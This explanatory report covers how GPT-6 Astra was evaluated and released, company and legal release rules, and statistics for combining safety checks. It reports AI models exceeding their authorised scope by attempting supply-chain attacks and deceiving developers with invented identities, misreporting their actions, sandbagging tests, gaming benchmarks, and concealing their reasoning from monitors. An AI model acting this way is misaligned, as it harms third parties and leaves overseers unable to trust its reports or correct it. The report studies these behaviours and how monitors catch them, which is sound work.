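Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. Researchers gave models rules for that reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rule in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. When the rule was to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

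This weakens other signals too. OpenAI instructed both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, which researchers call sandbagging, and to hide it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI admits that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. Its findings that Astra is below the Critical level for biological risk and below the High level for AI self-improvement therefore depend partly on Astra not having sandbagged the tests. The Critical rating for hacking doesn't depend on this, because a working attack proves that the model has the ability.

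Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the bait, these monitors caught every attack, including those Astra tried to hide. In sabotage tests, a specialised monitor with access to the full record caught almost all the sabotage, although OpenAI's production system sometimes gave it too low a priority to alert the security team.

### The test in which Astra did worse than Sol

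The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Astra would attack outsiders. According to Willison, AISI reported in August that agents had attacked real targets during its own tests. AISI had given those agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the programs that detect and block harmful hacking. For the Astra test, AISI used language models to simulate every tool and website, so Astra could not reach any real system.

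In each run, Astra faced a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. It sometimes left the exercise and attempted a supply-chain attack, trying to slip malicious code into software that other people rely on. It invented identities to deceive developers and made honest contributions first to win their trust. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

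AISI published a comparison of Astra with Sol on 28 September. The Next Web reported that in this comparison, with the cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The 29.2% differs from the card's 12%, presumably because the two figures come from different sets of runs or different ways of counting. The card gives no figure for Sol on this test, so on launch day its readers could not know that Astra had done worse than the model it was supposed to improve on.

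Part of the difference may reflect skill rather than willingness to attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that Sol starts an attack in 20% of runs and completes a third of those attacks, while Astra starts one in 30% of runs and completes nearly all of them. Sol would then complete attacks in about 7% of runs and Astra in about 29%, although Astra starts them only one and a half times as often. Completed attacks are still what matter to a customer whose code is at risk.

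This doesn't explain why Astra never attacked OpenAI's bait. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on similar traps but did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. That training may have carried over better to forbidden targets inside an exercise than to the open internet. Ignorance of the rules is an unlikely explanation, because Astra considered the exercise's scope in every high-risk run that AISI checked for this. It often asked for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

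Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes spotted actual errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nobody can be harmed, AISI's result is much weaker evidence about how it would behave in real use. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope. AISI was still studying the effect when OpenAI published the card.

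AISI's result should probably count for more than OpenAI's zero, because it shows that Astra can go badly out of scope under some conditions, while a zero on two planted services is weak evidence of how Astra behaves in other situations. OpenAI added a similar caution to the card on 9 September, six days after the launch.

### How OpenAI could release it anyway

OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model rated Critical if the company considers its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI used separate safeguards against malicious users and against misbehaviour by the model.

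OpenAI's main protection against malicious users was to give different people different versions of the service. Ordinary users get a model that refuses most advanced hacking requests, with classifiers as a second barrier. Accounts that look risky get a stricter model. Vetted defenders can apply for a programme called Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI asked Astra to write code proving that a flaw can be exploited, the model completed 2.4% of the requests with the ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI could therefore release the model widely while letting only a smaller group use most of the ability that had earned it the Critical rating.

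Vetting customers doesn't help if the model goes beyond what an honest customer asked for. OpenAI relies mainly on training to prevent this, and added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a task. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent, some damage may happen before it intervenes. It also can't automatically pause certain requests from other companies' software, because it can't link them into one conversation. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) pointed out before the launch that false alarms can also stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

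Incidents inside OpenAI shaped these decisions. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back a larger run for future versions until 28 August. In an August account of its security work, OpenAI said a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until they met stricter requirements. The monitor now used on customers' agents is modelled on the one OpenAI uses on its own.

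OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The group and the leaders both used an internal report that OpenAI has published only in summary, partly because the details could help attackers. Outsiders can examine many of the test results but can't fully check the leaders' judgement about the safeguards.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

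Astra's launch also produced two very different scores on one benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
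|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct its understanding of the game each time. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

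ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels each one.

The 37-point gap is not a sign of gaming, because ARC Prize published both results itself and nothing in its description suggests that the adapter gives the model the rules or the answers. OpenAI had also disclosed the effect before Astra's release. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the same two features, which OpenAI had tried with GPT-5.6 Sol.

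A misleading comparison spread after the launch. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra's score was about eight times Sol's, not thirteen. If the two settings also tripled Sol's score on ARC Prize's test, Sol would get about 23%, and Astra's lead would be roughly fourfold. Astra is far ahead in all of these comparisons, so the mistake exaggerated a real improvement.

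OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores of 99% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench in a sentence that mentions neither the harness nor the possible contamination. The higher ARC-AGI-3 score is more useful for judging risk because it is closer to the most the model can do. But the set-up that produced it is harder to inspect, since ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

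### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Much less is public about the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September, and Reuters repeated, that OpenAI was shelving the model's October release after internal safety tests. According to press accounts, the model had become better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks, but worse at being honest about its actions and staying within its authorised scope.

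OpenAI published a long system card for the first Astra, including results from outside testers. The public knows only whether GPT-6.1 got better or worse in each area. No figures have been published for how much the model improved, how often it misreported its actions or exceeded its scope, or what rates OpenAI would have accepted, so the public can't tell whether GPT-6.1 was much or only slightly worse than the first Astra.

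Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra fits the reasoning OpenAI gave for releasing Astra. In the system card, OpenAI calls the model's own alignment the main protection in a large release and says, "There is no substitute for this." It accepted weaker monitoring of Astra because its tests showed that Astra respected restrictions better than Sol did. GPT-6.1 apparently respected them less well than Astra, so the argument for releasing Astra no longer applied.

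Restricting access would also have helped less. Vetting customers can keep hacking tools from strangers, but it doesn't protect an honest customer from a model that oversteps its instructions and then misreports what it did. The misreporting makes the overstepping worse because if an agent deletes the wrong files and reports the mistake, the user may be able to restore them, but if it reports success, the user won't know that anything is wrong.

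GPT-6.1's improvement and its faults may have had the same cause. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to models being too eager to finish the task and interpreting the user's instructions too loosely. Training that makes a model more persistent could help it complete more tasks, but also make it more likely to get round an obstacle it should have respected. If so, some of GPT-6.1's better results on difficult tasks might have come from actions that users would not have allowed, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

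### Sceptical readings

Critics of the Astra launch mostly objected to what OpenAI emphasised. Socket, a security vendor, complains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left out independent findings that undercut its portrayal of Astra as far better behaved. That criticism of the announcement is fair, but OpenAI did include AISI's main findings in the system card. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, also states plainly that Astra is harder to monitor.

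Gizmodo contrasts that admission with a 2025 paper, co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that called monitoring written reasoning valuable but "fragile". Astra uses looped Transformers, which reuse the same layers of the network so that a model can compute more before it writes anything. Some safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself. They fear that other companies will take the design further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but it hasn't yet found the cause.

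Commercial motives could explain both decisions. OpenAI had a strong reason to sell GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, and a Critical rating advertises a model's power as well as its danger. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra sacrificed less revenue because customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, and another public incident so soon after the Hugging Face incident would have been very damaging. But a decision that helped OpenAI's reputation could also be correct on the evidence. If OpenAI published the fault rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders could judge whether the faults were serious enough to explain withholding it.

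### After September

OpenAI kept releasing other models in the same family. On 22 September it launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rated both High rather than Critical for hacking, and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. GPT-6 Sol never attacked the bait in OpenAI's test. But in another test, it followed unauthorised instructions on a simulated message board in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, compared with 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for the original Astra.

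On 29 September, a day after the news about GPT-6.1, OpenAI added "dots", always-on agents that run on the original Astra, to Astra's system card. An agent that works all day without supervision has more opportunities to exceed its scope, so dots will depend heavily on Astra staying within scope, which is why OpenAI preferred it to GPT-6.1. OpenAI has since used staged access again for GPT-6 Cyber, which also has a Critical rating.

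## What company policies and laws require before release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after its leaders judged the safeguards sufficient, a judgement the company's written policy leaves to them. Anthropic and Google have similar policies and also make the final decision themselves. Lawmakers in Europe and several American states have begun to add duties that a company can't waive.

The company policies cover only the worst outcomes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. GPT-4o's flattery and the bugs in Claude Code fall far below that threshold. For such faults, users depend on looser promises, such as those OpenAI made about model behaviour in May 2025.

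An invented case helps to compare the policies. A developer plans to release an assistant called Heron 2 on Monday. The assistant scores well below the danger level on an automated test of biological knowledge, but a virologist who then uses it for a week concludes that it could guide a beginner through making a known pathogen.

### The evidence each company must collect

OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every model that its framework covers. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a dangerous level. It can also order a "deep dive", such as red teaming by experts, a laboratory study or an assessment by an outside organisation. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, decides whether to recommend one. If the automated scores are low, the group may conclude that no further action is necessary, in which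 case nobody would have asked the virologist to try Heron 2.

If the group orders deep dives only after high scores on automated tests, the deep dives won't catch a dangerous model that those tests score too low. OpenAI reduces this risk by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, giving it the best available tools and treating the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. It also plans to run periodic deep dives to check the automated tests.

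Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives experts a more direct influence. Under it, the company sets "alert thresholds"; crossing one means that a model may reach a critical level of capability before its next full assessment. Google can base these alerts on experts' views as well as test scores, so the virologist's judgement alone could trigger one. It also considers outside evaluations and data from live use, but only "as appropriate". It may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

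Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes its main safety document, the Risk Report, every three to six months rather than with each release. The report covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and includes test results, safeguards and the company's reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic also publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Heron 2 would get one only if Anthropic judged it to be that much more capable.

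None of the three companies commits to A/B testing or a staged rollout in these policies, although OpenAI lists gradual release to wider groups as a possible safeguard.

According to Google's technical reports on the Gemini models, the people who build a model run development evaluations during training and use the results to improve it. A different group inside Google runs assurance evaluations, which inform the release decision. As a precaution, this group keeps its test prompts from the developers, who learn only the general findings, for example that the model gives too much detail about explosives.

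Keeping the prompts private is a sensible defence against Goodhart's law. It makes a rise in the assurance score stronger evidence that the model has improved than a rise in the development score. The defence weakens if testers reuse the same prompts for many versions, because even general feedback gradually steers training towards the test. Both groups work for Google, so separating them does more to protect the data than to shield the testers from commercial pressure.

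### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. He or his delegate also appoints the group's members and chair. He can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

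Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has added a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. However, OpenAI says only that its decisions at these stages "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, according to its November 2026 account.

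Anthropic's chief executive makes release decisions with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They receive the Risk Report and the staff's written feedback on it. After deciding, they share both with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report. If the virologist worked at Anthropic and her objection was part of the feedback, many people would know that the chief executive had overruled her.

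Anthropic may argue that its model adds little danger because competitors' models pose the same risk anyway. If this argument plays a major role in its decision to go ahead, the two executives can't decide alone, and the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. OpenAI and Google may also take competitors' models into account. OpenAI says that if it reduces its safeguards for this reason, it will announce the change and keep them stronger than the competitor's.

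Google doesn't say who decides, so an outsider who thought it had ignored the virologist wouldn't know whom to hold responsible. Its framework refers to "the appropriate governance function", and the section on governance is three sentences long. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on the Frontier Risk blog, considers the framework an improvement overall but calls that section "thin" and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

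### What happens when the evidence conflicts

None of the three companies promises to investigate every conflict between signals before releasing a model. OpenAI's advisory group weighs "the totality of available evidence" and can ask for a deep dive, but it doesn't have to do so when an expert's judgment conflicts with a test result.

OpenAI comes closest to a rule when it addresses sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests. It proposes either finding a test method that overcomes the problem or using a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. This helps only if somebody already suspects sandbagging. Under the second option, if Heron 2 scored 40% but testers thought it could reach 70% without sandbagging, OpenAI would treat it as a 70% model.

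After an alert, Google has to assess how close the model is to the critical level. If it decides the model is still far from that level, it may change the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the alert was too sensitive, but it also lets Google turn off a correct alert.

Anthropic asks external reviewers of its Risk Reports to publish any disagreement with the main claims. It must commission a review only if the trust requests one, or if a report covers a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Reviewers then have 30 days to comment, but Anthropic can make its decision without waiting for them. The review doesn't require Anthropic to resolve a disagreement between two of its own tests.

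### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce serious risks. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which a company can follow to show that it complies. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer must combine several kinds of evidence:

- evaluations of the model, which can include benchmarks, red teaming and studies of how much it helps people
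- evidence from outside the model, such as research literature, incident data and interviews with experts
- tests by independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator
- monitoring after release.

The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself, but it must explain its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. If later evidence seriously undermines that reasoning, the developer must update its explanation. Of these texts, the code comes closest to requiring companies to deal with conflicting evidence. Heron 2's developer could still release the model, but it would have to justify doing so despite what the virologist found.

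The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company may show compliance without following the code, so the fines are for breaking the Act. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

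GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company policies served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes some of their promises enforceable but also gives them a reason to promise less.

OpenAI and Anthropic have put their legal commitments in documents separate from their own safety policies. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May for the EU and California, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the older framework goes beyond the law in places and may define catastrophic risk differently. The separation is practical, but it probably makes the promises that go beyond the law harder to enforce.

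California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The case may show how much a state can do after an incident, but it doesn't create a check before the next release. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits, but only from 2028.

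### The outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Outside testers normally get a short time with a nearly finished model. Apollo, for example, had three days with Astra. Embedded evaluators can also study how the company trained the model, question staff and look at incidents from internal use.

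At the end of that month, six companies signed the voluntary White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) found that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to. A company could therefore keep the pledge with a very limited audit.

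By December, both Anthropic and OpenAI had arrangements in place. Six METR employees had moved into Anthropic's offices in October, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They have about the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged conversations, the models' architecture and a few other categories. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it considers them excessive. The redactions can still matter a good deal, as they did in METR's November study at Anthropic. OpenAI, by contrast, had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

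Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture, will pay it for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's own policy bars conflicts of interest for the external reviewers of its Risk Reports, and Accenture might well not meet that standard. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's money, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company.

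OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR is studying alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training.

Apollo's assignment is the most relevant to conflicting signals. Its team of six has four months to check four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. If the tests showed no such behaviour but the records of internal use did, the same people would see both and could ask why. Apollo will publish its findings. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but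 not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi praises the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise because OpenAI gives each evaluator only the access its task requires, rather than an employee's access. ITPro reports that OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the scope may widen.

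Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them said publicly that they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. One of the two said former colleagues were afraid to speak.

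The published terms for Apollo and for METR's team at Anthropic cover access and publication but do not give either group the power to stop a release.

| Text | Evidence | Who decides | If signals disagree | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Automated tests; deep dives if the advisory group wants them | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse | The group may ask for more tests | Company policy |
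| Anthropic's policy | Capability and alignment tests in regular Risk Reports | Chief executive and scaling officer; sometimes also board and trust | External reviewers, if used, publish their objections | Company policy |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Early-warning tests; other evidence "as appropriate" | Unnamed governance function | An alert leads to closer assessment, but Google can change the threshold | Company policy |
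| EU code | Model tests, evidence from outside the model, usually external evaluators, monitoring | Developer, by its own criteria | Developer must update its reasoning if new evidence seriously undermines it | Voluntary code; the Act behind it is enforceable |
| White House accord | Monitoring and an outside assessment of safety practices | Developer | No rule reported | Voluntary |

### Discretion or fixed gates

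Developers want discretion partly because tests go out of date. In 2024, Anthropic stopped using tests chosen in advance to decide whether a model had reached a dangerous level. It argued that such tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Fixed deadlines also caused problems. Anthropic (2026) says it once finished a round of evaluations three days late, using the extra time to improve them. It then doubled the interval between rounds to six months.

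The danger levels are also hard to define. One of Anthropic's is reached when AI doubles the rate of AI progress. By its definition, if the effective scale of models normally grows 9-fold in a year, a doubled rate would make it grow 81-fold (9 × 9), or two years' progress in one. AI could also double the rate relative to what it would have been without speeding anything up, if progress would have halved without AI's help and AI kept it at the normal rate. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that this would not count. The clarification is defensible, but Anthropic made it while its models were doing a growing share of its research, so critics can reasonably ask whether the company changed the threshold because it was getting close to it.

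Anthropic's third argument is that if careful companies pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. Until February 2026, it was committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It still promises to delay a model able to automate AI research if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that the model is safe, but only for as long as the lead lasts. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

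Critics reply that a promise is most useful when keeping it becomes inconvenient. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees telling him that the old policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi doubts that Anthropic is trying hard enough to follow, on its own, the recommendations it makes for the whole industry. The people who make release decisions are also responsible for revenue, and CNBC reports critics comparing this arrangement to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis.

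OpenAI's rule for Critical models shows that even a requirement that looks fixed can leave a lot to management's discretion. In its 2025 framework, the company promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI would write that standard itself, and the halt would end once the company was satisfied with it. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting the document in August 2026, when it thought Astra might have reached that level, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*.

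The developers are right that today's tests are too weak for one score to decide a release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results mean much outside the settings where evaluators obtained them. But weak tests are also a reason to distrust a manager who relies on the favourable ones. A fixed rule about procedure would avoid the developers' objection because it doesn't depend on a score. For example, a rule could require Heron 2's developer to show the virologist's report to the board before Monday and to publish its reasons if it released the model. Anthropic already requires its board's approval when competitors' risks are a major part of its argument, and could extend that requirement to releases that its own experts oppose.

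## Combining the signals and explaining their disagreement

Company policies leave managers largely free to weigh conflicting evidence as they see fit. These are the main conflicts from 2025 and 2026 and how they turned out:

| Case | Signals in conflict | Which was right | Which prevailed | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Testers' unease; good A/B and offline results | Testers | A/B results, until the rollback | Training rewarded the same approval that the A/B test counted |
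| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | Rating of the experimental version; rating of the released one | The released version's rating | The experimental version's, in Meta's publicity | Meta tuned the ranked version for voters and didn't release it |
| Claude, August 2025 | Users' complaints; evaluations | Users | Evaluations, for some weeks | Three infrastructure bugs |
| Claude Code, spring 2026 | Users' complaints; internal tests | Users | Internal tests, for some weeks | A lower effort setting, a bug and a length limit |
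| SWE-bench Verified | Software tests; maintainers | Maintainers, on whether code was fit to merge | Software tests, in published scores | Tests that checked too little or ignored code quality |
| Calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 | Forecast of a fall; rise in live use | Live data | Unknown | Test software that differed from the live service |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | Estimates from 11 to over 270 hours | None that METR trusted | Other benchmarks and the long-term trend | Cheating by the model |
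| GPT-6 Astra's attacks on forbidden targets | OpenAI's bait test; AISI's simulated internet | Probably both, each in its own setting | OpenAI's result, with restrictions on use | Different situations, and perhaps awareness of the test |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Better task completion; worse honesty and respect for limits | Not public | Safety tests | Not public |

In the first six cases, the less favourable signal was right. That may be because of which cases become public. Companies publish explanations after a bad release, but outsiders rarely hear when a false alarm delays a sound model. So the table is poor evidence that warnings are usually correct.

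No kind of signal was right every time. Users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o but noticed that Claude had become forgetful, probably because forgetfulness is easier to notice than flattery. Gaming was the main cause of disagreement only for Llama 4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. More often, the two signals measured different qualities, or one came from a system that customers didn't use.

People usually found the cause of a disagreement by measuring something new. For example, Arena ranked the released version of Maverick, and METR had maintainers read patches that had passed the tests. Reweighting the old scores would not have explained either disagreement.

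### What three checks are worth

Suppose that 10% of a developer's candidate models have a serious defect. The developer runs three checks, each of which misses 30% of the defective models and passes 95% of the sound ones. If the checks err independently, a defective model passes all three with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, and a sound one with probability 0.95³ ≈ 0.857. The chance that a model with three passes is defective is then

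(0.1 × 0.027) / (0.1 × 0.027 + 0.9 × 0.857) ≈ 0.35%.

If the checks always err together, three passes say no more than one, and the chance is

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 3.4%.

Most real checks are probably somewhere in between. Suppose one defect in ten is of a kind that none of the three checks can detect, and each check independently misses 22.2% of the others. Each check still misses 30% overall, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222 ≈ 0.3. But a defective model passes all three with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222³ ≈ 0.11. If false alarms are still independent, 1.4% of the models that pass are defective, four times the share with fully independent errors.

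A fourth check with the same blind spot would reduce the 1.40% only to 1.37%, while stopping about another 4% of the sound models. A fourth check that misses 30% of every kind of defect, including those the other checks can't detect, would reduce the 1.40% to about 0.45%. A developer that already has many benchmarks will therefore usually gain more from a different kind of evidence than from another benchmark.

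### Where shared errors come from

Signals can share data or graders. OpenAI used users' approval both to train GPT-4o and to test it, and it used the same graders to make its forecasts for GPT-5.4 and to check them.

Checks can also share a blind spot because the same staff design and use them. For example, the Claude Code change that caused a bug deleting old reasoning had passed six kinds of check, according to a list from Anthropic quoted in the blog ice-ice-bear (2026). If each check had independently missed 30% of faults, all six would have missed the same fault less than once in a thousand times (0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007). It is much more likely that the checks shared a blind spot for sessions left idle.

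The bug did have other visible effects. ice-ice-bear explains that every affected request missed the cache, which stores earlier work so that the servers needn't repeat it. This is why users also complained that their usage limits were running out unexpectedly fast. A count of cache misses doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answers, so it is unlikely to have the same errors as a coding benchmark.

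If a model behaves well whenever it detects an evaluation, many checks can miss problems at the same time. A dozen clean results from recognisable tests may then provide little more evidence than one. Monitoring real use is less vulnerable to this.

Developers can measure how much their checks overlap by planting known defects. If two checks each miss 30 of 100 planted defects and their errors are independent, they should miss about 9 of the same defects. If they miss 25 of the same defects, the second check adds little, because it catches only 5 of the 30 that the first missed.

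### Veto, weighted score or investigation

Under a veto rule, a model must pass all three checks. If each check wrongly stops 5% of sound models and the checks' errors are independent, the rule stops 14% of sound models (1 − 0.95³).

A weighted score instead lets good results make up for bad ones. With three pass-or-fail checks of equal weight and a pass mark of two, it becomes a majority vote. Under a third rule, the developer releases a model that passes everything, stops one that fails everything, and investigates any mixture. The table assumes independent errors, and that an investigation reaches the right answer 90% of the time. Of 1,000 candidates, 100 are defective:

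| Rule | Defective models released | Sound models stopped | Models investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check decides | 30 | 45 | 0 |
| Two of three must pass | 22 | 7 | 0 |
| All three must pass | 3 | 128 | 0 |
| Investigate mixed results | 9 | 13 | 191 |

A majority vote ignores a single failure, which can be evidence of a defect even when the other two checks pass. A defective model fails exactly one of the three checks with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.189, and a sound one with probability 3 × 0.05 × 0.95² ≈ 0.135. Since sound models are nine times as common, a model with one failure has about a 13% chance of being defective, up from the 10% the developer started with.

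The number of signals also affects how developers can combine them. OpenAI checks hundreds before a release, according to Lambert's blog, Interconnects. With 100 equally weighted signals, a few testers' doubts would hardly change the total. But if any one of the 100 could veto a release, and each had an independent 1% false-alarm rate, 63% of sound models would be blocked (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). A veto is therefore practical only for a short list of checks.

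That list should include the checks for harm that a rollback can't undo, such as tests of hacking ability. Weighted scores are better suited to choosing among candidates that have already passed those checks.

For most other conflicts, investigation is the best of the three rules if the developer holds the release while it investigates. OpenAI came close to adopting this rule after the GPT-4o release, when it concluded that it should be critical of metrics that conflict with qualitative testing. The rule takes a lot of work, since in the example the developer has to investigate almost one model in five. It also can't help when all the checks miss the same fault, because then there is no disagreement to investigate.

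### How to find the cause of a gap

An investigator should first record which snapshot, harness, users and tasks each result came from. Many gaps end there, because the two results turn out to describe different models. If they don't, the investigator can test the remaining explanations by changing one thing at a time, starting with whatever is cheapest:

| Explanation | Check | Result that points to it |
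|---|---|---|
| Noise | Repeat both measurements on new samples, with enough tasks | The gap shrinks towards zero |
| Bug | Sort results by server, software version and session; undo one change at a time | Failures cluster in one group and stop when engineers undo the change |
| Changed user mix | Give the old and new models the same requests | The gap disappears |
| Different quality measured | Have reviewers read the cases in conflict, without knowing the scores, and give reasons | Both results hold up, for different reasons |
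| Harness difference | Run the same model on the same tasks in both harnesses | The score changes with the harness |
| Contamination | Use new private tasks, and test an older model that can't have seen the originals | The suspected model loses more than the older one |
| Gaming by the model | Close the loophole, keep the tasks and read the transcripts | The score falls, and the transcripts contain the shortcut |
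| Gaming by the developer | Retest the released version and obtain the scores of all the variants | The published score came from a special or selected version |
| Evaluation awareness | Change only the cues that reveal a test | Behaviour changes with the cues |

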